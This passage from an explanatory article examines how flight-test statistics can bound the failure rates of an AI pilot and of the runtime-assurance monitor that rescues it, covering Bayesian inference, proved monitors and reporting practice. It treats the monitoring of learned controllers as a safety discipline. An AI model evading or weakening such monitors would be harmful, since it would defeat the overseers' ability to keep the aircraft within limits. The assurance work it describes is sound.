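The chance of doubling the record without a failure is therefore 50%. If one unchanged version of the AI pilot had flown all 17 hours in December 2022 without a failure, the rule would give it a 50% chance of flying another 17 hours without one. For a 95% chance, the further flight time could be only about 54 minutes.

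Statistics can still be useful in flight tests despite these results. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. A research aircraft flying over a desert range with a safety pilot also has to meet a much less demanding failure rate than an airliner.

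Faster computers have made millions of simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that passes or fails each run is correct, rather than whether there were enough tests. If the simulator leaves out wind, a million successful runs provide no evidence that an aircraft can stay inside a geofence on a windy day.

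### Starting from earlier evidence

A team usually begins flight tests with some evidence, such as simulations, laboratory tests or records of a similar system. Conservative Bayesian inference, the method used in the 2019 road-testing study, combines that evidence with the test results. The team states only a limited belief, such as being 80% confident that fewer than one flight in 1,000 will fail. The calculation then uses the least favourable case consistent with that belief.

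Suppose the team wants 95% confidence that no more than one flight in 100 will fail. In the least favourable case, the failure probability is exactly 0.1% if the team's belief is right and just over 1% if it is wrong. If θ is the team's initial confidence, its confidence after n flights without failure is

θ × 0.999ⁿ / (θ × 0.999ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.99ⁿ)

| Initial confidence in 1 failure per 1,000 flights or fewer | Failure-free flights needed |
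|---|---|
| None stated (zero-failure bound) | 299 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that, with fairly high initial confidence, this method could reduce the necessary testing to a feasible amount. But the reduction is justified only to the extent that the initial confidence is. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an assessor who claims a median time to failure of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing must essentially have believed the million-hour figure from the start.

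A developer's past success is also limited evidence that its next project will be reliable. If all four of its earlier projects met their reliability targets, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the fifth an 83% chance of meeting its own. That figure assumes the new project is similar to the earlier ones.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes two extensions that would suit flight tests. One lets an assessor use evidence from before a software change, provided they can justify their assumptions about whether the change was an improvement. The other, called confidence bootstrapping, limits how much a new system operates at first and allows more as safe operation accumulates. Both come from work on self-driving cars, and an aircraft team would have far fewer operating hours.

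### Three claims about the same aircraft

Flight results can support three different claims:

- The learned controller is safe, meaning that it rarely or never heads toward a limit.
- The monitor works, meaning that it detects the danger in time and the backup recovers the aircraft.
- The combination is safe, meaning that the aircraft stays within its limits with both in place.

If an AI pilot flies for an hour without needing an intervention, the flight supports the first claim. It is little evidence for the second, because the flight would have looked the same with the monitor switched off. The zero-failure formula leads to the same conclusion. Only the times the monitor had to act count as trials of the monitor, and with no trials, its failure probability could be as high as 100%. The flight does show that the monitor raised no false alarm.

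Every deliberate attempt to break a limit tests the monitor, whether a pilot steers toward a geofence or engineers install a defective network. These attempts provide no evidence about a properly trained AI pilot, because the controller's behaviour is part of the test plan.

| Event | Learned controller | Monitor and backup |
|---|---|---|
| Safe flight, no intervention | Evidence for | Evidence only that false alarms are rare |
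| Necessary intervention that works | Evidence against | Evidence for |
| Needless intervention | Little evidence | Evidence of a false alarm |
| Deliberate attempt to break a limit, stopped in time | No evidence | Evidence for |
| Limit broken without an intervention | Evidence against, unless deliberate | Evidence against |

Tests designed to trigger the monitor can provide many trials in a short time. The F-16's Auto GCAS made more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in about 141 flight hours, while the same hours of ordinary flying might not have required any. If all the recoveries were correct and independent, we could say with 95% confidence that the system's failure probability is at most 0.19% per recovery.

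#### Combining the two results

The accident rate is the rate at which the learned controller needs rescue multiplied by the probability that a rescue fails. Suppose an AI pilot flies for 100 hours and needs two rescues, both of which work. These flights alone show only that the accident rate is at most about 0.03 per hour, or one every 33 hours. They also show that the controller needs rescue at most 0.063 times per hour.

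The team then deliberately tries to break the limits 300 times, and the monitor stops every attempt. This puts an upper bound of 1% on the monitor's probability of failure. Multiplying the two bounds gives at most one accident in about 1,600 hours, with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold.

This calculation is valid only if the deliberate attempts are as hard for the monitor as the situations the AI pilot creates. They may be easier, because a pilot who steers at a geofence on purpose usually has working sensors. If one in ten real emergencies involved a position fault that affected both the AI pilot and the monitor, and the monitor missed half of those, it would miss 5% of emergencies, five times the bound from the deliberate tests.

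Butler and Finelli show how hard it is to test for shared failures. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Even if they fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably find no joint failure. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

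#### Proving the monitor instead

A monitor simple enough to prove correct offers a way around this problem. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a safety system with one complex channel and one very simple channel. Testing supports a claim about how often the complex channel fails, and analysis supports a claim that the simple channel is perfect. *Reliability of Monitored Systems* (Rushby) defines a perfect channel as one that never fails in operation.

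*Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) restates the main result, that the system's failure probability is no higher than the complex channel's multiplied by the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. If an AI pilot (the complex channel) needs rescue on one flight in 100, and its monitor (the simple channel) has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is one failure in 10,000 flights.

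The multiplication works because a perfect monitor handles the AI pilot's hardest cases just as well as its easiest. The same argument cannot apply to the AI pilot. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that software for autonomous vehicles, which relies on imperfect machine learning, cannot be expected to be free of faults.

For runtime assurance, "perfect" has to cover the sensors, the vehicle model and the backup as well as the monitor's code. Littlewood and Strigini add that proofs can contain mistakes and apply to a description of the system rather than the system itself. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Without such figures, it is hard to justify assuming a 1% chance of imperfection rather than 10%, and assuming 10% would make the bound ten times weaker.

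Flight tests of a proved monitor are still useful because they can expose false assumptions. The Guardrails load-factor overshoots did so in only a few test points.

### What a useful report would state

Readers can calculate these bounds only if the test team publishes the necessary numbers:

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Flight hours, all test points attempted, and how often the aircraft approached each limit | Gives the number of trials |
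| Interventions | Every action by a filter, safety trip or pilot, with its cause | Shows how often the controller needed help |
| False alarms | Interventions the aircraft did not need | Shows how much the monitor interferes |
| Missed detections | Limits broken without a timely intervention | Shows how often the monitor fails |
| Software version | The versions of the controller and monitor on each flight | Shows which flights can be counted together |
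| Simulation error | Predicted and measured results for the same manoeuvres | Shows how far to trust simulated tests |

The team needs data from a source other than the monitor's sensors, such as ground radar, to find missed detections. It can identify false alarms by simulating what the controller would have done next from the aircraft's state just before each intervention.

Pilot interventions need the same scrutiny. In Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), Joslin, a former military test pilot, proposes a rating scale for them. The evaluator answers yes-or-no questions to classify the situation as normal, abnormal or an emergency, then records whether the pilot followed an existing procedure or had to improvise. Joslin also wants the team to check whether each intervention was appropriate, because a pilot who takes over unnecessarily can reduce the safety margin.

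NASA's encounter-by-encounter report on the 2016 DAIDALUS flights shows that this level of detail is practical.

#### Official guidance

The Defense Department's 2025 guidebook recommends that test teams record performance, events and anomalies under runtime assurance, and that they track major and minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions over time. It notes that runtime assurance lets a team explore unusual situations more safely, but that the monitor must also be verified and validated. The guidebook is advisory, and its chapters on test coverage and runtime assurance set no minimum number of flights or interventions.

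The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In these tests, the military checks whether a system can do its job in realistic conditions.

The guidebook also suggests certifying a system for a few tasks first and adding more as evidence accumulates. An AI pilot might qualify for intercepts in clear weather before anyone relied on it in cloud. The first flights then have to represent a narrower range of conditions, so a small number of them can support a useful claim. To predict when a system will be good enough for the next task, the department recommends fitting a curve to its falling failure rate. Such a curve can help while failures are still common enough to count, but it cannot establish a failure rate too low for the tests to produce any failures.
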